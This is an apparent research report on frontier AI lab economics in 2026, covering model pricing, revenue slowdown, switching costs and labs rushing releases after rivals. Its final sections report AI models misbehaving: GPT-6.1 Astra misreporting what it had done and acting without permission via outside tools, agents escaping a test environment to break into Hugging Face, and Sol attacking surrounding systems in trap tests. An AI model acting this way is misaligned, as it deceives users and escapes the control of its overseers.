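Anthropic released Opus 5 on July 24, about six weeks after Fable's launch. It cost half as much as Fable and beat it on a range of tests. Opus 5 scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 60 for Fable and 59 for Sol. It also did better at two sets of office tasks and at reasoning about images. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar games and measures how efficiently it learns the rules, Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and the next-best model, Sol, scored 7.8%. Fable remained better at recalling facts and made things up less often, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so some customers still had a reason to pay for it.

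Opus 5 overtook Fable in business spending within a month, according to the Ramp data that Hammond cited, and may have done so almost immediately. On the July list, Opus 5 had 3.5% of spending after eight days on sale and Fable had 8.0% after a full month, so customers were already spending about 1.7 times as much per day on Opus 5. The two models were much closer in Vantage's sample, at 31.6% and 28.4%. The developers in that sample who kept using Fable either valued something the benchmarks don't capture or had not yet switched.

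Opus 5 can't have caused Fable's slow start. Most of the month covered by Ramp's August figures came before July 24, and customers were already spending three and a half times as much on Opus 4.8 as on Fable. But Opus 5 is probably why Fable's share then stayed at about 11%, when it might have grown as customers finished testing Fable.

It's also hard to tell from the success of Opus 5 which of Fable's problems mattered most, because Opus 5 fixed nearly all of them at once. It was cheaper, had no 30-day retention rule, rerouted fewer requests, and was available in ordinary subscriptions. Price is still the most likely main cause, because it affected every customer, while the retention rule and the biology restrictions affected only some. Offering Fable for a month at the price of Opus 4.8, with its restrictions unchanged, would have shown more clearly how much price mattered.

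Anthropic built a cheaper model, Opus 5, that most customers preferred to its flagship, which is encouraging for a lab considering a sealed facility. Opus 5 may be partly a derivative model. Anthropic said that its training data included text generated by other models, without saying which ones, and that it had deliberately left cybersecurity tasks out of the training. A lab that could reliably build models like Opus 5 could seal a model like Fable and lose few customers. But if Opus 5's quality comes from new training methods that would have improved Fable just as much, the lab's next top model could reopen the gap between its best model and its cheaper ones.

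### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 twice, and Ramp has published only combined figures for the strongest models. Ramp reported that Opus, Fable and Sol together made up 45% of the tokens its customers bought in early September, down from a peak of 53% in August. Kharazian (2026) reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that those three model lines and OpenAI's Astra together accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% in September.

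These totals show that businesses still spend most of their AI budgets on strong models, but not how much goes to the strongest. Opus earned five times as much as Fable on the July list, and if the October total splits similarly, Fable's share is small. That share could equally have risen, because Fable 5.1 made cached text much cheaper, which helps customers who run long coding sessions, and Fable 5.2 cut the main price by 20%. But Anthropic also cut the price of Opus by 20%, so in December Fable still costs twice as much per token as Opus.

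## Enterprise buying and price cuts in the second half of 2026

Businesses that passed over Fable mostly bought another Claude model. From July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also a strong alternative. Both labs lowered prices through the autumn, and Anthropic's growth slowed sharply.

The cause of the slowdown matters to a lab that is considering withholding its best model. If customers left Anthropic because OpenAI had a better model, they would leave that lab too. If they stayed but paid less because cheaper models had become good enough, a technical lead brings in less revenue than it seems to. The second explanation fits the figures better, although OpenAI's new models won it some business.

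### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public, and on November 2 it added its results for July through September. Revenue was $16.956 billion, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This replaces the $16.8 billion figure that circulated in October.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Gain on the previous quarter | Growth |
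|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | not given | not given |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion | 144% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | 47% |

Anthropic's percentage growth was bound to fall, since another quarter of 144% growth would have required $28 billion in sales. But sales also grew by $1.4 billion less than in the second quarter, which is stronger evidence of a slowdown.

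The slowdown seems to have begun in August. Annualised revenue of $65 billion in July means about $5.4 billion for the month, which leaves $11.5 billion for August and September together. That implies growth of roughly 4% a month, compared with about 18% a month between May and July. If the $65 billion reflected only the last days of July, growth afterwards was nearer 10% a month, still a sharp drop.

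Existing customers were not leaving in large numbers. Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, counting anyone who left as zero. Anthropic's was about 900% at the end of September, so its customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much. Most of that increase could have come before August, though, so the figure is weak evidence about the slowdown.

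### Did OpenAI's models take the business?

OpenAI's revenue grew by only 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Then it launched the GPT-5.6 models, and its revenue from business customers rose 32% between June and July. OpenAI made its deepest price cuts only at the end of July, so the new models, rather than the cuts, probably produced most of that increase.

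It's less clear that the sales came from Anthropic, which was also growing fast in July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had gone through a period when its models were weaker in practice. He pointed out that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that Fable had its data retention problem, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

The timing doesn't fit this very well. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in the spring, when its revenue was more than doubling in a quarter. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, after growth had already slowed. Sol did arrive at the right time, but Opus 5 followed it within weeks and scored two points higher on the Intelligence Index.

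Market share is a better test, because customers leaving for OpenAI would have shifted the split between the two labs. On Ramp's July list, the ten Claude models had 63.0% of spending. In late October, Anthropic had 60.5%. A loss of that size would cost Anthropic about 4% of its revenue, far too little to explain the change in growth. OpenAI also grew slowly in October. Kharazian reported that businesses on Ramp spent 2.1% more on OpenAI's tokens than in September and 0.5% more on Anthropic's. Because both leading labs slowed down together, the most likely cause is something that affected them both.

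Menlo Ventures' yearly report on business AI, *2026* (2026), estimates each lab's share of what companies spend on model APIs and gives a similar split.

| Lab | Share of API spend, 2025 | Share of API spend, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it has a reason to like these numbers. But its figure for Anthropic, 64% of the two leading labs' combined sales, is close to what Ramp found in card and billing records. Google's fall is striking given its low prices. Those prices may explain part of it, since a lab can process many tokens and still earn little revenue.

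### The price cuts

OpenAI and Anthropic both cut the prices of their cheap models far more than those of their strong ones. OpenAI cut prices by up to 80% on two lesser models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, three days after the Chinese developer Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, according to 许 in the Chinese business news report *AI交易裂缝扩大*. In October, Anthropic cut the price of its cheapest line by 90% with the launch of Haiku 5.5, to match Luna, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*.

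| Model | Place in its lab's range | Price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Cheapest line | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Cheap model | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Strongest in its series | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Second model | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Strongest on general sale | 20% |

After these cuts, the ratio of Sol's price to Luna's was four times what it had been at launch. A manager who had been willing to pay the original premium for Sol might well reconsider.

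Chinese models affected prices even though few customers switched to them. Ramp found that only 3.6% of businesses used open-source models and thought the true number was probably lower. Menlo Ventures puts open-source models at 19% of business usage but 4% of spending, which implies that their tokens cost less than a fifth as much as tokens from closed models. The Next Web reported that OpenAI cut its prices after corporate customers grew cautious and shifted some tasks to cheaper Chinese models. The Luna price cut made OpenAI cheaper than some of those Chinese models.

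#### The $600 million

In its amended filing, Anthropic attributes a decrease of about $600 million between the second and third quarters to "price reductions introduced as part of new model versions and contractual discounts" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Without that decrease, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Anthropic's gain was $1.4 billion smaller than its earlier one, and the price cuts account for about two-fifths of that difference.

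The full effect of cheaper AI could be larger or smaller than $600 million. The figure covers Anthropic's own prices, so it seems to leave out revenue lost when a customer moved from Opus to Sonnet, or when a rival won a new project with a low price. In the other direction, some customers used Claude more because it was cheaper, and their extra spending counts as growth in usage. SaaStr adds that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. But Anthropic was still selling Opus 5 in September, so most of that saving will show up in the fourth quarter.

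The filing also makes it less likely that Anthropic cut prices because it had plenty of chips. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on computing power rented at short notice, which it says costs significantly more than the same capacity under its long contracts. That expense was a main reason an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. A lab paying extra for chips would normally keep prices high to limit demand. The simplest explanation is that competitors' prices largely forced Anthropic to cut its own, although its newer models may also have been cheaper to run, and some of the rented chips may have gone to research.

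#### Effective prices

The average price customers paid per token fell much faster than the list prices of strong models. On Ramp, the effective price fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in early September. It fell another 21% in the month before the November index. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) noted that no single token price captures all activity, but that several public indexes had fallen sharply.

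A firm's effective price per token can fall without any price cuts if the firm adds work on cheaper models. Suppose it buys 50 million tokens on a strong model at $2 per million and 50 million on a middling one at $1, for an average of $1.50. If it then adds 100 million tokens of simple work on a model that costs $0.25 per million, the average drops to about $0.88, even though the firm is spending more than before.

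Ramp's separate figures for the two labs are therefore hard to attribute to a price war alone. Between August 1 and early September, OpenAI's effective price fell 38% to $0.48 and Anthropic's fell 22% to $0.90. Kharazian told Roytburg that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power", since it had charged nearly double OpenAI's price all year, but that this advantage was shrinking. 许 cites an index from the company Ornn, in which Anthropic's effective price fell from more than $1.70 in mid-September to $0.83 in October. The two indexes differ widely on the September price, so they are mainly useful for showing the direction of change.

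In October, spending on AI by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% while the price per token fell 21%, so they must have bought roughly 29% more tokens. Investors had hoped that lower prices would increase usage enough to raise total spending, but the increase did little more than offset the price cut, and labs had to serve the extra usage for almost the same revenue.

### Summer holidays and slower growth in coding

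Business AI use depends heavily on people being at work, and many offices are quiet in August. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that only 6.3% of the week's tokens fell on a Sunday in the third quarter, down from 9.8% in late 2025. The third-quarter share is almost the same as the Sunday share of ordinary card purchases. If agents were working around the clock without supervision, holidays would hardly affect usage.

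The heaviest spenders cut back in August. SaaStr reports that among the top 1% of firms on Ramp, median spending per employee fell 13% from July to August and rose 11.7% in September, which looks a lot like a summer dip. But as late transactions came in, Ramp revised its July figure from about $7,400 per employee to $8,000 and then to $9,873, a larger change than the dip.

SaaStr also tested whether a summer slowdown could be large enough to explain Anthropic's $1.4 billion shortfall, which was about 8% of the third quarter. The December holidays, the only seasonal dip with data behind it, reduced spending by about 20% for two weeks, or roughly 3% of a quarter's spending. The summer dip would have to be more than twice as large to explain the whole shortfall. The third quarter also had one more US working day than the second.

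Summer holidays probably made August look worse than it was, but they can't explain why spending barely grew in the autumn. Spending rose by less than 2% in October, when engineers were back at work and it should have jumped if holidays had been holding it down.

Prices explain more of the slowdown than either summer or OpenAI's models, but not all of it. Anthropic's spring growth came largely from engineers adopting coding agents, and a company can adopt them only once. In October, engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department, and that spending was below its summer high even though usage had risen. Customer support grew from 0.8% of the total in June to 13.3% in October, probably because companies were deploying chatbots. Kharazian expects this kind of work to go to fast, cheap models, so it may not replace the lost growth in sales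 of strong ones.

### Why strong models sell and the strongest sells less

According to Ramp, Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra together accounted for 69.5% of business spending in October, while Fable alone accounted for 8.0% in July. These figures are compatible because buyers compare each model with the next one down.

In the summer's CursorBench results, Fable cost about $9 more per task than Opus 5 and scored half a point higher. If that half point means one more solved task in 200, a firm using Fable pays about $1,800 extra for each additional success. Very few coding tasks are worth that much. Opus 5 itself cost $8.23 per task. Compared with a hypothetical model that costs $2 and solves ten fewer tasks in every 100, each additional success from Opus 5 costs about $62, which is less than an hour of an engineer's time at many companies. A manager could therefore sensibly insist on Opus 5 over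 the cheaper model and refuse to pay for Fable.

These are averages, so a firm with unusually hard problems could see a much larger gap between the two models. This would fit the small group of heavy Fable users in Vantage's data.

The 69.5% figure can easily overstate demand for strong models. It was slightly higher than September's, which Kharazian called an area of reprieve for the labs. But when cheap models become much cheaper, strong models can account for a larger share of spending even if customers use them for less of their work. Suppose strong models process half of all tokens at $2 per million and cheap models process the other half at $1. Strong models then account for 67% of spending. If the cheap models' price halves and customers move a fifth of their strong-model work to them, strong models' share of tokens falls to 40%, but their share of spending rises to 73%.

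Demand may have been shifting toward mid-priced models. Ramp found in early September that the growth in token use was coming from models such as Terra and Sonnet. In a September 25 note cited by 许, Goldman Sachs estimated that total demand for tokens had grown about 18-fold since December, while demand for high-margin frontier models had grown half as fast.

#### Cheaper defaults

Many companies made the choice centrally. In the spring, some firms had encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible. Amazon and Meta dropped their token-use leaderboards in May, and Microsoft cancelled Claude Code subscriptions, according to Roytburg. Microsoft sells its own coding assistant, so cost may not have been its only reason. By September, companies were using firm-wide defaults to steer employees to cheaper models.

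Other companies choose a model to suit each task. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes several. Adobe's marketing agent uses a cheap model to select the relevant background material, then passes the prompt to a larger one. Upwork, a freelance marketplace, handles repetitive tasks, such as matching people to projects, with small models it has tuned, and keeps large models for open-ended work. PayPal moved its shopping agent to a smaller, faster model during testing, before customers used it.

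A company set up this way still buys strong models, but only for the steps that need them. Kharazian (2026), in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, expects good cheap models and specialised, token-efficient ones to threaten both labs' revenue growth. A lab that sells only derivative models would find plenty of demand for small ones, but it would be selling them in the part of the market where prices fell by 80% to 90% in a few months. A derivative model as good as Opus would avoid most of that price drop.

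### A few customers pay most of the bill

Roughly 850 firms, or 1% of the more than 85,000 businesses that use Ramp, supply 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the median firm in the top 1% spent $10,200 per employee on AI, while the median firm overall spent $16.32.

Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated among its largest customers. 许 cites an estimate by YipitData, a market research company, that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers supplied 46% of its revenue in August, up from 25% a year earlier. That share is lower than Ramp's figure, but the two have different bases. Ramp counts all the businesses on its platform, including the many that buy no AI, while YipitData counts only Anthropic's customers. According to Anthropic's filing, two unnamed customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025.

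Kharazian describes these heavy spenders as mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, so a shortage of venture funding would hit many of them at once. Some of that funding comes from investors in the labs, such as Coatue, which invested in both Anthropic and the parent company of Cursor, a coding tool that buys Claude tokens in bulk.

Concentrated demand makes it riskier for a lab to withhold its top model. A few hundred technically skilled firms can quickly notice when a rival has a better model, and each has enough at stake to act. Losing ten of them could cost a lab more than losing thousands of ordinary customers.

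It also makes restricted access look more practical than it did under Glasswing. Rijo reported that by September 2026, about 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous twelve months, and more than 1,900 had brought in over $1 million. A lab could vet 250 companies, but the biggest customers are probably not the ones it would most like to approve. A coding tool such as Cursor gives its own users access to the model, so approving Cursor would in effect approve all of them.

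### How hard it is to change models

In October, VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Forty-seven percent said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system in the past year while keeping the rest of the application.

| Among companies that replaced a model | Share |
|---|---|
| Needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering | 70% |
| Needed more than a month (included above) | 36% |
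| Needed almost no effort | 13% |
| Found the new model as good or better | 55% |
| Had to rework the application, or went back to the old model | 45% |

About a third of the companies surveyed had gone through a replacement that took weeks or longer, and only about 6% had found it easy. Switching could be even harder than these figures suggest, because companies with the most difficult systems may never have tried. The figures also include upgrades from one Claude or GPT model to the next, because the survey didn't distinguish these from switches to a different lab.

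Much of the work of switching models comes from the software around them. Engineers write prompts, tools and tests to suit one model's behavior, and a replacement "just maybe acts differently", said Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box. He thought this software affected results more than the choice among current frontier models did. PayPal had trained models further on its own examples, but it had to repeat the training with each new model and now does less of it.

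The survey qualifies the 2025 claim that businesses switch within weeks. A company can decide to switch as soon as a better model comes out and still take a month to do it, with a fair chance of giving up. Upwork's head of platform engineering said he would happily change models in the middle of a coding exercise, but in a live system he would "probably stick to the existing model".

Coding agents are probably easier to replace than the applications in the survey, because an engineer can try a different one without rebuilding a product that customers rely on. Since engineering teams do most of the spending, switching costs may protect a smaller part of a lab's revenue than VentureBeat's figures suggest.

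Switching costs also protect a lab less if it withdraws its best model than if it never sells it. If the lab never sells it, customers have built their systems on its second-best model and can leave them alone, so a rival has to be good enough to justify weeks of work. If the lab withdraws it, customers have to test and rework their software even to move to the same lab's second-best model, so they may as well test a rival's model too.

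## Releases that labs brought forward after a rival's launch, 2022 to 2025

Labs have to decide how to respond to a rival's launch well before customers change models, which may take weeks. After ChatGPT came out in 2022, Anthropic and Google released chatbots they had been holding back. OpenAI promised to speed up its releases after DeepSeek launched R1 in January 2025, and reportedly did so after Google launched Gemini 3 that November.

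Competition probably sped up three of the four releases that followed. There is much less evidence that competition led a lab to sell a stronger model than it had planned to. Only Anthropic went from withholding its best model to selling it, and it had no other product to sell at the time.

### Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* reports that Dario Amodei had never seen such a powerful chatbot and knew that releasing it could make Anthropic rich. Singh's *Anthropic* (2026) describes employees debating on Slack whether to release it. Some feared that if Claude succeeded, other labs would rush out their own chatbots with less testing.

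OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and a race among AI labs began. Anthropic launched Claude three and a half months later, in March 2023, after a few partners, including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo, had been testing it for months.

Anthropic has said that other labs' progress changed its decision about releasing Claude. In March 2023 it wrote that it had begun deploying Claude once the best publicly available models had come closer to matching it. On a podcast in February 2026, Amodei said that once someone else had set off the arms race, Anthropic could release its model too, and that waiting had probably gained the world a few months, according to NDTV.

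If a lab is withholding a model to avoid starting a race, it has little to gain by waiting once a rival has launched. A lab that seals its best model for security would face the same commercial pressure as Anthropic did, but it would still have its original reason to hold out, because a rival's launch doesn't make the weights any easier to guard.

#### What the delay cost

Amodei called the delay "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo wrote that the delay likely cost the company billions of dollars. Neither gave a calculation, and the loss would be hard to estimate. ChatGPT was free, and a start-up of 50 people might not have been able to pay for the computing power to serve that many users. A hit in the summer of 2022 could have attracted investors to fund it, but OpenAI could also have overtaken Claude within months.

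Even if Anthropic did lose billions by withholding Claude in 2022, that figure is a poor estimate of what a lab would lose by withholding one of several models. Anthropic had no other model to sell in 2022, so withholding Claude left it without a product. When it withheld Mythos in spring 2026, it was selling Opus, and its revenue kept growing fast. The lasting harm in 2022 was probably that millions of people got used to ChatGPT before they had heard of Claude. A lab that already had a well-known product would be less exposed to this harm.

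By Amodei's account, Anthropic preferred to wait as long as nobody else had released a chatbot, and to release one once somebody had. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each player is happy to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, which doesn't quite fit, because in that game each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so restraint can't last. In an assurance game it can, but OpenAI had not agreed to wait, and Anthropic's restraint lasted only until the lab most eager to launch had done so.

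### Bard

Google had been ready for longer than Anthropic. Its chatbot Meena had run inside the company until interest faded. Google announced LaMDA, a language model trained on dialogue, in May 2021, and PaLM, a much larger language model, in April 2022. It had not opened any of the three to the public as a general-purpose chatbot.

Google declared a "code red" in December 2022 over ChatGPT's threat to its search business. It told its LaMDA team to prioritize a response to ChatGPT over other projects, according to an internal memo quoted by International Business Times. Google also asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help, according to Search Engine Land. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, announced Bard on February 6, 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch and one day before Microsoft planned to present a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT built in. The public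 got access to Bard in March.

The memo is strong evidence that ChatGPT changed Google's priorities, since it names ChatGPT as the reason. The evidence that Google moved the launch date is weaker. ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* notes that nobody outside Google knew whether it had planned on February all along, though other reports had expected May. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said that Google had thought Bard too immature to show the public before its strategy changed. His statement and the timing of the announcement, a day ahead of Microsoft, make it likely that Google moved the date.

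Google, however, chose to release a weaker model than its best, though it was under as much pressure as any lab in these four cases. The World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023) reported that Pichai said Bard would run on a "lightweight" version of LaMDA that needed much less computing power. His reason was the cost of serving many users, not protecting the larger model.

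Google's demonstration of Bard, which ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, included a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. A bigger model might well have made the same mistake. But in May, about two months after Bard opened to the public, Google moved it to PaLM 2, a newer and stronger model. A lab that plans to rely on derivative models needs them to be much closer to competitors' models in capability than the lightweight LaMDA was.

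### OpenAI and DeepSeek's R1

On December 20, 2024, before R1 was released, OpenAI announced o3, its strongest reasoning model, and a smaller version, o3-mini. Outside researchers could apply from that day to test the models for safety, according to Willison's live notes from the event. OpenAI said o3-mini could be out by the end of January. On January 17, Sam Altman wrote that the company had finalized a version of o3-mini and would release it in about "a couple of weeks", according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*.

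Three days later the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. Altman replied on January 28, and BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* quotes his reply in full. He called R1 impressive, particularly for its price, said OpenAI would deliver much better models, and added, "we will pull up some releases".

OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek's R1. Sam Altman had said on January 17, before R1 came out, that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away, so R1 can't have brought the date forward by more than a few days. R1 may have had more influence on the terms of the release. OpenAI included o3-mini in ChatGPT's free plan, which had never had a reasoning model, when anyone could already use R1 for free.

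The full o3 is a better test of whether R1 made OpenAI release models sooner, because it was the company's top model. In February Altman said that OpenAI would not release o3 separately and would make it part of GPT-5. He changed his mind in April, and o3 came out on April 16, twelve weeks after R1. OpenAI had already launched Deep Research, an agent that used a version of o3 to write reports from web sources, for Pro subscribers on February 2. GPT-4.5 followed at the end of that month. Altman didn't say which releases he was bringing forward. They could have included Deep Research or GPT-4.5, but no release that spring clearly came earlier than it would have without R1.

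R1 was a serious competitor mainly because it was cheap. The obvious response was a good small model, and OpenAI had one ready. A rival that had clearly beaten o3 would have put a different kind of pressure on OpenAI, and what happened at the end of the year was closer to that.

### Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. It topped the public leaderboards and impressed even OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman. On December 1, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red", the phrase Google had used about ChatGPT three years earlier (Fortune, 2025). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) quotes him as writing that "we are at a critical time for ChatGPT". He wanted the product to be faster, more reliable and easier to personalize. To free up staff for this, he told them to delay work on AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's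 *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

OpenAI also had a new model, GPT-5.2, nearly ready. According to a Verge report reproduced by Awesome Capital (2025), the company had planned to launch it later in December but moved the date up to December 9 because of pressure from competitors. Altman reportedly said that OpenAI's next reasoning model was ahead of Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on December 11, ten days after the memo and 23 days after Gemini 3.

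Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products, gave a different account, telling reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Simo and The Verge's sources could both be right. Nobody builds a model like this in ten days, so the memo can't have produced GPT-5.2, but it could easily have changed the launch date.

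If OpenAI had meant to launch GPT-5.2 by the end of December, customers got it at most 20 days early. The original date may not have been firm. The Verge's reporter wrote, in the longer copy of the article on Techyes, that OpenAI's planned dates often shift because of technical problems, a shortage of servers or rivals' announcements.

GPT-5.2 brought OpenAI roughly level with Google. According to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 tied at 62 on Artificial Analysis's coding index, and GPT-5.2 led by 99% to 96% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. OpenAI did respond to a stronger rival with its new flagship, but it had been about to sell that model anyway, so the main drawback of its response was the delay to its other products.

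### Less time for testing

A lab that brings a launch forward has to cut some of its work, and safety testing is easy to cut because much of it comes at the end. There is evidence that both Google and OpenAI cut safety testing to launch earlier.

In February 2023, thousands of Google employees saw internal messages from colleagues warning against launching Bard. In March the company overruled an official risk assessment to let the launch go ahead, according to reports summarized in Tech.co's *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI*. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* also describes unease inside the company about lower standards for launching AI products. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority, and Fortune (2023) reported that the company had called Bard "experimental" from the start. Calling it experimental warned users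 to expect mistakes but didn't address the complaint that managers had overruled the staff who assessed the risks.

The evidence about OpenAI comes from a Financial Times report published in April 2025, a few days before o3 came out. The newspaper spoke to eight people, some on OpenAI's staff and some at outside testing groups, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, and that people involved said the work had become less thorough. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations quicker, and its head of safety systems said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

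The report seems to conflict with OpenAI's decision to invite outside safety testers in December, nearly four months before o3 went on sale. Both could be true if testers spent most of that time on early versions and received the finished model only days before its launch. Further training can change what a model can do, so tests of an early version may miss abilities that the finished model has. OpenAI's point about automation is reasonable, since an automated test can cover in hours what used to take people weeks, but automation is less reassuring about dangers that nobody has yet thought to write a test for.

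The sources blamed the shorter testing on competition in general and did not tie it to R1. The problem also seems to predate R1. Windows Central connected the report to the 2024 departure of Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment work and thought the company was putting products ahead of safety. The reports on GPT-5.2 describe an earlier release date but no cut in testing. Anthropic's delay in 2022 gave it extra months to test Claude.

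A lab that keeps its top model sealed may still test a new derivative model for only days before selling it, if it rushes the release in response to a rival's launch.

### Which model the labs sold

| Release | Time after the rival's launch | What the lab sold | Without the rival's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, March 2023 | 3.5 months | Its main model, until then withheld | Probably later |
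| Bard, announced February 2023 | 68 days | A small version of an older model | Probably later |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 11 days | A small version of its top model | About the same date |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 23 days | Its new flagship | Later the same month, by most accounts |

OpenAI's two responses in 2025 were much faster than the responses to ChatGPT, mostly because it had models almost ready for sale. A lab with a finished model can respond to a rival within days by moving up the release date. To respond that quickly, a lab that withholds its top model from release must have a derivative model ready, and making one takes time and chips that it might prefer to use for research.

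OpenAI and Google had no policy of permanently keeping their best models off the market, so their decisions can't be used to test whether competition would end such a policy. Anthropic came closest to having one in 2022, but dropped it within months. By then its reason for the policy no longer applied, and it had no other product. Its release of a Mythos-class model in June 2026 is also weak evidence that competition forced a sale, because Anthropic had planned the release before a rival caught up. OpenAI shelved a finished model in 2026 while strong competing models were on sale.

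Google and OpenAI both responded to rivals with smaller models. Google's Bard failed to hold the company's place after ChatGPT launched, while OpenAI's o3-mini did well enough after R1 to gain the company some time, probably because o3-mini compared better with what customers could get elsewhere. For eleven weeks after o3-mini came out, OpenAI sold it to everyone and offered the larger o3 only inside Deep Research. Commercially, this was close to what a lab with a sealed facility would have to do, and OpenAI managed it during the excitement about DeepSeek. However, OpenAI was not trying to protect o3 from theft, and the weights were still on machines that served customers.

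## GPT-6.1 Astra and the rules labs set for rivals' releases

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a new flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before launch because it had done badly in safety tests, even though rivals were selling strong models. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale in mid-November, and business spending on OpenAI's models kept rising slightly in the meantime.

OpenAI gave up fairly little by doing this because the gap was short and its existing flagship was only three weeks old. A lab that planned to withhold its best model for years would need a stronger reason to keep doing so once rivals released theirs. The labs' written safety policies don't provide one, since they mostly let a lab relax its safeguards if a competitor is less careful.

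### Why OpenAI dropped the model

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the Wall Street Journal article that broke the story, reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and Codex in October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

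The Journal described the release as scrapped, while Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) called it a delay. Both descriptions are fair, since OpenAI turned to making later models safer instead of repairing this one, but customers soon got one of those later models. They waited about two to six weeks for a new flagship, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have launched.

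Many customers would have disliked the faults that Jain described. An engineer may waste a day discovering that an agent falsely reported that its bug fix had passed the tests. OpenAI therefore probably gave up less revenue than the model's abilities alone would suggest. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a lab that withholds a model to prevent theft, because buyers wouldn't mind if the model's weights were badly guarded.

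### The earlier delay to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had already held back the previous flagship that summer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on August 10 that the company was pausing parts of its work on Astra but would eventually release it. Axios thought this might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing work on a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

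Two events prompted the delay, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early tests also suggested that Astra might reach "Critical", the level of hacking ability for which OpenAI's safety policy requires the strongest safeguards. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and held back one large training run until August 28.

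OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating and said the safeguards were now good enough for release. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also set a trap based on the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model facing a very hard task would attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI still initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

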